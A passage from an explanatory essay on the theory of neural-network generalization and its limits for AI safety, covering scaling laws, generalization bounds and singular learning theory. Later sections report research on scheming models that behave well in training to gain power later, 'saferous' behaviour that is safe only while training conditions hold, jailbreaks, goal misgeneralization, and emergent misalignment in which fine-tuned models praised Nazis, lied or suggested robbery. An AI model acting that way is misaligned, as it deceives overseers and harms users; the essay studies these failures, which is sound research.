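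*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked estimate of an upper bound on a typical language model's loss on new tokens. Loss is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The typical model has a training loss of about 2 nats, and the bound allows its loss on new tokens to be at most 1.8 nats higher. These losses mean that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 per cent in training, and is guaranteed to typically give it at least about 2 per cent on new text. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11 nats.

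Other bounds are weaker. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of GPT-2, a small model, at 14.84 bits per token. The measured loss is 7.37, and random guessing gives 15.62. With 32,000 samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to about 20, which is vacuous because it exceeds the loss from random guessing.

The tightest recent results are for fine-tuning. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They first trained a large update to the model, then trained a far smaller one to imitate it and rounded each number in the smaller update to one of five values. The small update kept between 84 and 97 per cent of the large one's accuracy. The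 accuracy guaranteed with 95 per cent confidence was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy. Their formula implies that the entire update fits in less than a kilobyte.

These bounds have three limitations that matter for alignment. Nobody can calculate them before training, because they depend on the finished network's training error and compressed size. They also describe the compressed network, and may not hold for the original. And they assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. The bounds from Lotfi and colleagues are narrower still, because they cover only what might come next after passages in the training text. Zhu and colleagues write that their own bounds fail when the domain shifts, unless someone has labelled examples from the new domain. Anyone who has those examples can test the model directly. Even in the original domain, a test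 on 4,096 fresh questions would measure accuracy to within about 2 points. The compression bounds mainly add an explanation: a network that fits a lot of data and has a short description can't have done it all by memorizing.

### Scaling laws

For forecasts before training, developers use scaling laws, which they fit to measurements much as engineers fit Paris's law to cracks. They train many small networks, record the final losses and choose constants to match. The best-known formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022:

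L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, they got roughly

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The small exponents make progress expensive. To halve the last term, a developer needs nearly seven times as much data.

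Developers can use the formula to decide how to divide a given amount of computation between parameters (N) and training data (D). Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. The values of N and D that minimize the loss for a given number of operations both grow roughly as the square root of that number, so a developer with 100 times the computation should use about 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data. At the scale of Hoffmann's largest model, this works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now use well over 20, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run.

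DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, or roughly one per parameter. *EfficientLLM* (2025) recounts that Hoffmann's team tested their conclusion by using about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed both Gopher and a model with 530 billion parameters. The refitted formula gives losses of about 1.98 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. The refit came two years after both models, so these losses are an illustration, not a forecast. The original experiment was a real test, though, because the team chose Chinchilla's design from a formula before building it.

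OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation, according to its 2023 technical report. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

Developers can still misjudge the error. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the confidence intervals on Hoffmann's fitted constants were implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The conditions under which the laws hold are also loosely defined. Simon and colleagues describe the laws as holding within a family of architectures, and the constants change with the kind of data. Nobody can yet calculate the exponents in advance for realistic networks, so developers need to do small training runs for each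 new recipe.

### From loss to abilities

Users care about what a model can do, and a small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, an exam-style test covering many subjects, although their losses differ by only about 0.02 nats according to the formula.

Across the GPT-2 family, Lotfi and colleagues found a 97.9 per cent correlation between average accuracy on a range of tasks and an estimate of the loss that they bound. But the family has only four sizes, and an average over tasks can hide differences between abilities. When they compressed models, for example, recall of memorized facts declined faster than pattern recognition. The chat versions of another family, LLaMA, had worse guarantees on next-token prediction than the versions without dialogue training, so a model can become more useful to its users while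 its loss gets worse.

Individual abilities can seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that much of this comes from how researchers score the answers. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time, independently, will succeed on 11 per cent of questions. At 90 per cent per token it succeeds on 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent on 90 per cent. Steady improvement per token can therefore look like a sudden jump in the test score. Knowing this helps researchers predict an ability if they already know what the task requires and can measure partial progress on it in small models, but it doesn't help with abilities that nobody has thought to measure.

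OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But it also reported a task on which extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction. In this task, called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

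Misbehaviour is harder to forecast than programming skill because it barely affects average loss. If a model's loss on one token in a million is 11 nats instead of 2, the average rises by 0.000009 nats. This is far below the error of any scaling law, whether or not that token begins something dangerous.

### Choosing the learning rate for a large model

Developers also want to know which settings to use for a network that is too expensive to train twice. The most important setting is the learning rate, and its best value normally changes with the network's width (the number of artificial neurons in each layer).

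A neuron in a layer adds up n weighted inputs. The weights start out random, so their contributions partly cancel and the total grows only as √n. Training changes the weights in ways that tend to add up, so the total effect of those changes grows as n. A learning rate that suits a narrow network therefore changes a wide one too much at each step. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, corrects for this by scaling the initial weights, the output and the learning rate with width. With Adam, a standard training method, the learning rate for the middle layers should be inversely proportional to width. If 0.004 works best at a width of 256, the rate at 8,192 should be 32 times smaller, or 0.000125.

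μP came out of work on infinitely wide networks. Simon and colleagues explain that such networks behave in one of two ways, depending on how strongly the designer scales down the output. In the "lazy" case the internal features stay practically frozen during training, and in the "rich" case they adapt to the data. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out the scaling that keeps networks of any width in the rich case. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning cost 7 per cent as much as the large training run.

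This is a similarity rule, like matching the Reynolds number in a wind tunnel, and it saves money. But the theory strictly applies only in the limit of infinite width, and Simon and colleagues accept that it does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at practical widths. It also predicts a good setting for training but not what the trained network will do.

### The edge of stability

Training also follows a regular pattern that researchers noticed first and partly explained later. The sharpness of the loss is its curvature in the steepest direction. Consider a loss with a single parameter, ½λx², whose sharpness is λ. One step of gradient descent gives

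x → x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

If η is 0.02 and λ is 90, each step multiplies x by −0.8, so x jumps from side to side but gets closer to zero. If λ is 110, the factor is −1.2, and each jump is larger than the last. The boundary between shrinking and growing jumps is λ = 2/η, which is 100 here.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that sharpness rises during successful training until it is about 2/η, the stability boundary, then hovers at or just above that value. They saw this in several architectures and at several learning rates. If the loss had constant curvature, sharpness above 2/η would make the jumps grow without limit. But the curvature of a real network's loss varies, and larger jumps push the parameters towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down.

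A developer can calculate 2/η before training, and the measured sharpness comes out close to it. But the clearest results are for gradient descent that uses all the data at every step, while developers train large models on small batches with adaptive methods. Theorists have only partly extended the explanation to this kind of training. They also can't yet explain why sharpness rises or how it relates to what a network learns.

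### Learning mechanics

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a single science. They give five lines of evidence:

- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. If all the nonlinear parts are removed, the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and larger networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones. If the network is instead approximated as linear in its parameters, theorists can predict its average error on new data accurately.
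- Very large networks become simpler to analyse, as gases do when physicists treat the number of molecules as infinite. The lazy and rich cases are the main example.
- A few overall measurements obey simple laws, such as scaling laws and the edge of stability.
- Theorists can separate the effects of different settings, as with μP. Another example is that doubling both the learning rate and the batch size, while halving the number of steps, often leaves the course of training almost unchanged.
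- Different systems arrive at similar results. Two image generators with different architectures produce nearly the same picture from the same random noise, and the internal representations of vision and language models grow more alike as the models improve. How alike they look depends on the measure of similarity.

The linear approximation is the closest thing here to a theory of generalization. It quantitatively predicts error on new inputs from the structure of the data and the architecture. However, networks in this approximation don't learn new features, so it tends to overestimate how many examples a real network needs. There is some evidence that fine-tuning changes a language model little enough for the approximation to be reasonable. If so, the approximation could matter for alignment, because developers rely on fine-tuning to shape a model's behavior.

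Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to have seven qualities. It should be fundamental, starting from the training process itself, and mathematical, making exact statements about quantities. It should be predictive, by which they mean that simple, repeatable measurements support it. It should be comprehensive enough to cover training, internal representations and final weights together, and intuitive enough to give insight. It should be useful, for example by providing rigorous foundations for AI safety. Finally, it should be humble, stating openly where it breaks down, which is close to naming a domain of validity. None of the seven qualities explicitly requires a stated error on each forecast, or forecasts about inputs unlike the training data.

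The authors acknowledge that their theory mostly concerns coarse averages over many weights and examples, and that it is meant to predict the average case accurately, not to give guarantees about the worst case. They expect it to fail for many small or specially built networks. They also say it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. These omissions are serious for safety, because a developer worries about the rare harmful act and has to describe it in terms of what it means to people.

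### Criticism and replies

*Quick Paper Review*, a critique from within the AI safety community, praises the paper as an overview but finds its applications weak. The reviewer thinks the case that some theory will exist is stronger than the case that it will be useful or broad. According to the review, researchers have so far used learning mechanics mainly to explain known facts, with the notable exception of μP, whose rules can also be found by experiment or from toy models. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind had not been useful for large language models. However, Simon's company, Imbue, says in its announcement that μP is used in production-scale training. Both accounts could be right if engineers use the scaling rules without caring about the theory behind them.

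The reviewer's more important objection is that learning mechanics offers no hope of identifying or auditing the algorithm that a particular network has learned. Even if it succeeded completely, it would therefore leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained.

Simon and colleagues anticipate this objection. They intend learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals as its psychology. They think all three are necessary. This is a reasonable research plan, but by placing physics furthest from psychology, they concede the objection for anyone hoping to apply the theory to alignment soon.

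They also reply to people who doubt that any theory is coming. Researchers have looked for one for decades, but deep learning became successful only recently, and its success has brought many more scientists and much more to measure. Large models are too complex for theorists to solve, but "local theories" of small parts, such as scaling laws, are already useful. They argue that human oversight requires a theory humans can follow, even if AI understands itself before people do. Whether local theories are enough for safety is a separate question.

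Some sceptics say that the field needs a theory of data instead. One commenter on the review said that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive that from the mathematics of the three tasks. The reviewer replied that the training method must matter too, since a rock can't generalize from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues also want theories of both. The commenter's example is close to the central problem in alignment, because without a measure of which tasks are alike, nobody can calculate how far good behaviour on one will carry over to another.

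### How the results score

The table sets each result against the four tests of an engineering-grade forecast.

| Result | Available before training? | States its error? | Names its domain of validity? | Held up on new cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical bound | Partly, since it needs the training error | Yes, but the margin is larger than 1 | Yes: data from the same source | Proved, but vacuous |
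| Compression bounds | No, they need the trained network | Yes | Yes: data from the same source | Proved, and fairly close to measured accuracy in the best cases |
| Scaling laws for loss | Yes | Sometimes, and not always correctly | Loosely: the same recipe and data | Yes, including long extrapolations |
| Task abilities from loss | Yes, for tasks that small models can partly do | Rarely | No | Sometimes |
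| μP | Yes | No | Loosely: wide networks of one design | Yes |
| Edge of stability | Yes | Not formally, though it is small in practice | Yes: training on all the data at each step | Yes, across several architectures |

Scaling laws come closest to passing all four. A team that fits one carefully, reports honest error margins and keeps to the same training recipe can forecast the loss of a model it hasn't built, much as an engineer forecasts how far a beam will sag. But loss is an average over text like the training text. So a company that wants to leave a model running its refund system overnight can use the law to help decide how large a model to train and on how much data, but not to predict whether the model will issue refunds it shouldn't.

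## Why does accuracy on familiar data not settle behaviour under new conditions?

Any finite set of examples is consistent with many different rules, and those rules can give different answers in every other case. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

### Safe and saferous

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. A learner has to work out a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. The training examples are that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, so that 0 gives 0. But another formula fits just as well:

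f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19

The product is zero at all three examples. At x = 0 it is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 19, so this function turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three examples, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0.

The second formula looks contrived, but it is hard to say why that should count against it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports expecting emeralds first examined after that date to be green and expecting them to be blue. Grue seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up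 with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would need a date to define green.

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the puzzle to AI safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training but stops holding once people use the system. They call behaviour "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe reply in the training data is also saferous, so training on those replies reinforces both behaviours equally. They add that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, can be seen as introducing such a condition.

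In the refund model's training data, a supervisor might approve every payment. The model could then have learned to handle refunds correctly in all cases, or only when a supervisor approves them. A million more supervised examples would not show which rule it had learned, because both rules give the same results on them. Only examples without a supervisor could separate the two, and the developers would have to think of that condition first. This does not show that networks learn rules that work only under training conditions, only that good training results cannot rule them out.

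### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes the count in the number example. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the training data covers m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For any input outside the data, k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible answer. A learner that assigns equal probability to all functions therefore gives each answer a probability of 1/k, which is no better than guessing. Any learner that beats chance on some functions does worse than chance on others.

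Experience with earlier problems doesn't get around this. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each earlier problem as a single example in one larger learning problem, where the same count applies. Learners therefore need some inductive bias that didn't come from data.

The theorem gives equal weight to every function, and nearly all functions look like random noise. The tasks people care about have patterns, so the theorem does not prove that learning them is impossible. It also does not distinguish new conditions from familiar ones, because it covers every input outside the training set, including a new photograph from the same source. If it proved that networks must be unreliable under new conditions, it would also prove that they are unreliable on such photographs, which they label well. It does imply that a forecast has to rest on the network's inductive bias and on how well that bias suits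 the task.

### A bound for changed conditions

The bounds on familiar data assume that new inputs come from the same source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied what happens when they don't. Their best-known result concerns a classifier h trained on a source domain S and used on a target domain T:

target error ≤ source error + ½d(S, T) + λ

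The source error is what an ordinary test on held-out data measures. The divergence, d, compares the two domains using the classifiers that training could have produced. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any one of these classifiers can achieve.

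The proof compares h with h\*, the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes estimating d as essentially training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best classifier is wrong half the time, the domains look the same and ½d is zero. If it is wrong 30 per cent of the time, ½d is 1 − 2 × 0.3, or 0.4. For a refund model with a 2 per cent error rate on the inbox, the bound would then guarantee an error rate of at most 42 per cent plus λ on its overnight requests. If the classifier is never wrong, ½d is 1 and the bound rules out no error rate.

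*Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) notes that engineers need samples from both domains to estimate d. To find λ, they also need the correct answers for the target samples, and with those they could measure the target error directly. In practice they usually assume λ is small, but *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) warns that if λ is too large, a classifier trained on the source can never be approximately correct on the target. Engineers cannot calculate either term for conditions that nobody has sampled.

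Saferous behaviour also makes the bound useless in a more basic way. If training could produce either a safe function or a saferous one, and E always holds in the source and never in the target, the two functions agree throughout the source but disagree throughout the target, so ½d is 1. This problem is hard to avoid because large networks can represent a huge variety of functions.

Using the same data more cleverly can't fully solve the problem. One popular method gives more weight to training examples that resemble the target inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues) describes pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data where this method greatly improves learning on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

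### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that underdetermination affects ordinary machine learning. In one of their examples, an epidemic, the number of infected people initially grows at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. An infection rate of 0.3 per day and a recovery rate of 0.1 fit the early case counts exactly as well as 0.7 and 0.5, since both pairs give growth of 0.2. But in the standard model, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and under 5 per cent with the second.

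They found something similar in image classifiers when they trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The copies were all about 76 per cent accurate on new photographs, with a standard deviation of around a tenth of a point. On pixelated photographs, their accuracy averaged about 20 per cent and varied more than ten times as much. A developer could not have told from the ordinary test scores which copies coped better with pixelation. Accuracy under new conditions often rises with accuracy on familiar data, so test scores are still useful, but chance can make networks with similar scores perform differently under new conditions.

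A network can also stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on about 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level. The failure became much rarer when the researchers put the coin somewhere else in just 2 per cent of training levels. That repair is simple, but it depends on knowing that the coin's position matters.

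### How training chooses between rules

For a simple enough agent, one can calculate which rule it will learn. Suppose it adds two weighted inputs and moves right if the total is positive and left if it is negative. One input is a constant, a, and the other is +1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. In training the coin is always to the right. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so if both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio a to 1. When the coin is on the left, the total is therefore proportional to a² − 1, so an agent with a = 2 moves away from the coin, while one with a = 0.5 moves toward it. Both agents perform perfectly in training and differ only in a constant that the programmer chose.

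Networks are too complicated for this calculation, so researchers look for general tendencies. The main candidate is simplicity bias. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews evidence that random parameter settings produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. A function's probability appears to fall roughly exponentially with the length of its shortest description. If every extra bit halves the probability, a function that takes 20 more bits to describe is about a million times rarer. Memorizing 1,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 3,300 bits, so a network with this bias would hardly ever memorize when a simpler rule fits.

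But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose measuring length relative to the information a learner already has, much as a short command can run a large program that is already on a computer. They also say it is not yet known whether neural networks' bias toward simplicity extends to all short programs. If their proposal is right, the length of a dangerous rule depends on what the network already represents. A language model trained on a lot of text about audits and surveillance might need very few extra bits to add "unless nobody is checking" to a rule.

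Researchers also disagree about where the bias comes from. According to the volume hypothesis, most of the parameter settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, so almost any method of finding one would work. The alternative is that gradient descent finds unusually good settings. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results, but those that counted against the hypothesis used at most 32 training examples.

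Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between, using networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They couldn't draw networks at random until one fitted the data, because the chance of guessing 600 ten-way labels is about 1 in 10^600. Instead they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It flips a few weights at a time and steers away from accuracies it has already visited, and the amount of steering reveals how many networks have each accuracy. The longest run took 645 hours. For the basic network on handwritten digits, the accuracies on new digits were:

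| Training examples | Typical network that fits them | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap shrank in most of their comparisons but never disappeared, so both explanations seem partly right. The shape of the network matters too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, in a simple setting, that the volume hypothesis fails for networks that are wide compared with their depth and holds for those that are deep compared with their width. These results cover only inputs from the same source as the training data, so they don't show whether the most common solutions also behave well on other inputs.

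### The dispute over counting arguments

Some people argue that training will probably produce misaligned systems because more of the possible systems are misaligned than aligned. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses one version of this argument. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training to gain power later. A huge range of long-term goals would give a model a reason to do this, while developers intend only a narrow range of goals. So, other things being equal, training is more likely to find a schemer than a model with the intended goals. Carlsmith preferred a loose version of the argument because he did not know how to weight the possibilities.

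Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize at all. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks mostly succeed on new data. Counting functions therefore doesn't predict which one training will produce.

This objection defeats the simple count, for the same reason that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't describe real learning. Defenders of the argument, including Hubinger, proposed counting parameter settings or programs instead, which gives simple functions more weight. Under that count, functions that memorize are rare, as experiments confirm, but schemers might not be. Memorizing takes more bits with every extra example, whereas a goal such as "get a high score" may take no more bits than the intended goal.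 The success of networks on new data is therefore evidence against complicated mistakes, but much weaker evidence against simple ones like the one learned in CoinRun.

A little experimental evidence points the other way. Researchers have made "poisoned" networks by training on real data plus extra examples with wrong labels. These networks fit the real data but do badly elsewhere, so they loosely resemble a saferous model. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), the volume hypothesis can explain why ordinary training never produces them. But the networks had to memorize the wrong labels as well as fit the real data, so this is again evidence only against complicated mistakes. Belrose has since co-written *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), an attempt to test the volume hypothesis by measurement.

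*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) turns the counting argument around. It concerns a proposed AI that only makes predictions and has no goals of its own. The paper argues that dangerous predictors are rare among those with any given loss, and bounds the chance of getting one:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The paper gives reasons to expect both numbers to be small. Applying this bound to a particular system would require good estimates of both, and C depends on the same inductive bias that is in dispute.

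### Singular learning theory

The most developed mathematical account of this bias is the statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains it through the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest. As ε decreases, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. This λ is unrelated to the one in the domain-adaptation bound.

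If the loss is w², the settings within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. An ordinary bowl-shaped loss with d parameters has a λ of d/2. But if the loss is a²b², either parameter can vary freely while the other is zero, so λ is ½ despite the two parameters. Most neural networks have a lot of this freedom. A smaller λ means that more parameter settings come close to the best fit, and the theory uses λ to measure simplicity.

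The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with some weight on every parameter setting and multiplies it by e^(−nL) after n examples, where L is the average loss. Around each solution, only settings within about 1/n of its loss keep much weight, and their volume is about n^(−λ). The total weight near the solution is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm, and leaving out smaller terms, gives the free energy:

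F = nL + λ ln n

The learner puts most weight on the solution with the lowest free energy. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A, but its λ is higher by 10:

| Examples, n | B's advantage in loss, 0.001n | B's penalty, 10 ln n | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | A |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | B |

In alignment, A might be the intended solution, a model that does what its human raters want, while B predicts what they will approve, including their mistakes. Copying the mistakes gives B a slightly lower loss. A Bayesian learner would then assign higher probability to A up to about 117,000 examples and to B after that, even though the kind of data stays the same.

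When two solutions have equal losses, the one with the lower λ gets more weight, by a factor of n raised to the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of 10,000 to 1. Safe and saferous solutions have equal losses by definition. If representing E uses up some of the network's freedom, the saferous solution has a higher λ, so the safe one gets more weight. But Levine stresses that the theory doesn't guarantee that the favoured solution will be the intended one rather than a shortcut.

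### What researchers have confirmed

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models. The theory's connection to the stages of ordinary gradient training, including in the transformer networks behind language models, is a conjecture.

Researchers can't calculate λ by hand for large networks, but they can estimate it near a trained solution by adding noise to gradient descent and measuring how much the loss rises. Levine reports that the estimate jumps at certain moments in training, as new internal structure forms. Most of this work is on fairly small networks and its validation is preliminary, though related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model.

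The theory may also help explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later, and suddenly, does well on new data. Networks trained to add whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number often do this. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact formulas for λ in some shallow networks and explains how the balance between two solutions with comparable losses can shift sharply towards the one with the smaller λ at a critical amount of data. *Patterning* (2026) targets λ using measurements that link the training data to a network's internal structure. If this works in large models, developers could use data to choose between solutions that perform the same on ordinary tests.

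These are explanations more than forecasts. Estimating λ for a large network requires the trained network, so it can't be done before the system exists. The theory's formula for the error on new data, λ/n, also assumes that the new data come from the same source as the training data.

A Bayesian learner also differs from gradient descent because it weighs every parameter setting at once, while gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point. Picking at random among all the networks that fit the data is a simple form of Bayesian learning, and in Pakman and colleagues' figures, with 30 examples, it typically gave half the accuracy of gradient descent. Gradient descent can also spend a long time in places where the usual definition of λ doesn't apply. That definition requires a minimum, but in a network with its nonlinear parts removed, the loss falls in steps separated by long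 plateaus, each near a saddle point, from which the loss can still fall in some directions. However, Levine cites work that derives gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian rule, so the two may be closer than they look.

Levine lists a one-dimensional version of the coin game as an open problem. A network with one hidden layer learns by copying perfect play, and the task is to calculate the probability that it will go right instead of to the coin when the two conflict. Mathematicians have the answer for agents that only add up weighted inputs, and it depends on how the inputs are encoded. They don't have it for networks of finite width, even with only two hidden neurons and a coin that never moves in training.

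## What has fine-tuning done to models that researchers did not foresee?

Since early 2025, researchers have repeatedly fine-tuned language models on narrow data and found that the models' behaviour changed in unrelated situations. In the best-known case, the training data was insecure computer code.

### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, on about 6,000 requests for help with Python programs. Each reply contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed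 examples.

How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of 20 per cent came from eight questions the team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The fairer estimate is the 6 per cent rate on 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

The team trained other copies of the model on two control datasets. One contained secure code, and models trained on it did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. In the other, the replies contained the same insecure code, but users requested it for educational purposes. This change removed the effect in the original tests, which suggested that the model was responding to what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

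Neither control is perfect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the secure dataset shares less than 5 per cent of its prompts with the insecure one, so they differ in more than code quality. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), later studies found that the educational version doesn't always eliminate misalignment.

Betley's team surveyed researchers who didn't know the results, and those researchers did not expect them, according to Owain Evans, a member of the team quoted in the commentary *On Emergent Misalignment*. After publication, some people on Twitter said the result was obvious.

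Other groups soon found the same effect with other training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers from every area caused misalignment, and correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that a team at Imperial College London got higher rates of misalignment from bad medical, financial and sports advice than from insecure code.

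Fine-tuning can produce misaligned answers even when the training data isn't harmful. *Position* (2026), a critique of this line of research, describes a model fine-tuned on odd aesthetic preferences that gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent replies (5.9 per cent). That is comparable to the 4 per cent another group got from fine-tuning on insecure code. If so, malicious intent in the training examples can't fully explain the misalignment.

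### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested two obvious remedies, mixing in good data and training on it afterwards. After fine-tuning on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. But when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the training data, the rate rose to 25 per cent. It was still 22 per cent when only 20 per cent of the data was insecure code.

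Similarly, models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations looked aligned on standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt contained hints of code.

In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip. This is close to the "saferous" behaviour that Ebtekar and colleagues defined, because the model is safe until some condition changes.

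Dubiński and colleagues also repeated the educational control with a newer model, GPT-4.1. After that training, the model was significantly misaligned when the test prompts said that the task was for educational purposes. The original team missed this because its test questions contained no such cue.

### Old bird names

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a stranger case, which they called weird generalization. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to respond to requests for a bird species with one of 208 outdated names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then answered questions on unrelated subjects as if it were someone from the 19th century. Nothing in the training data was harmful, or false by the standards of 1838.

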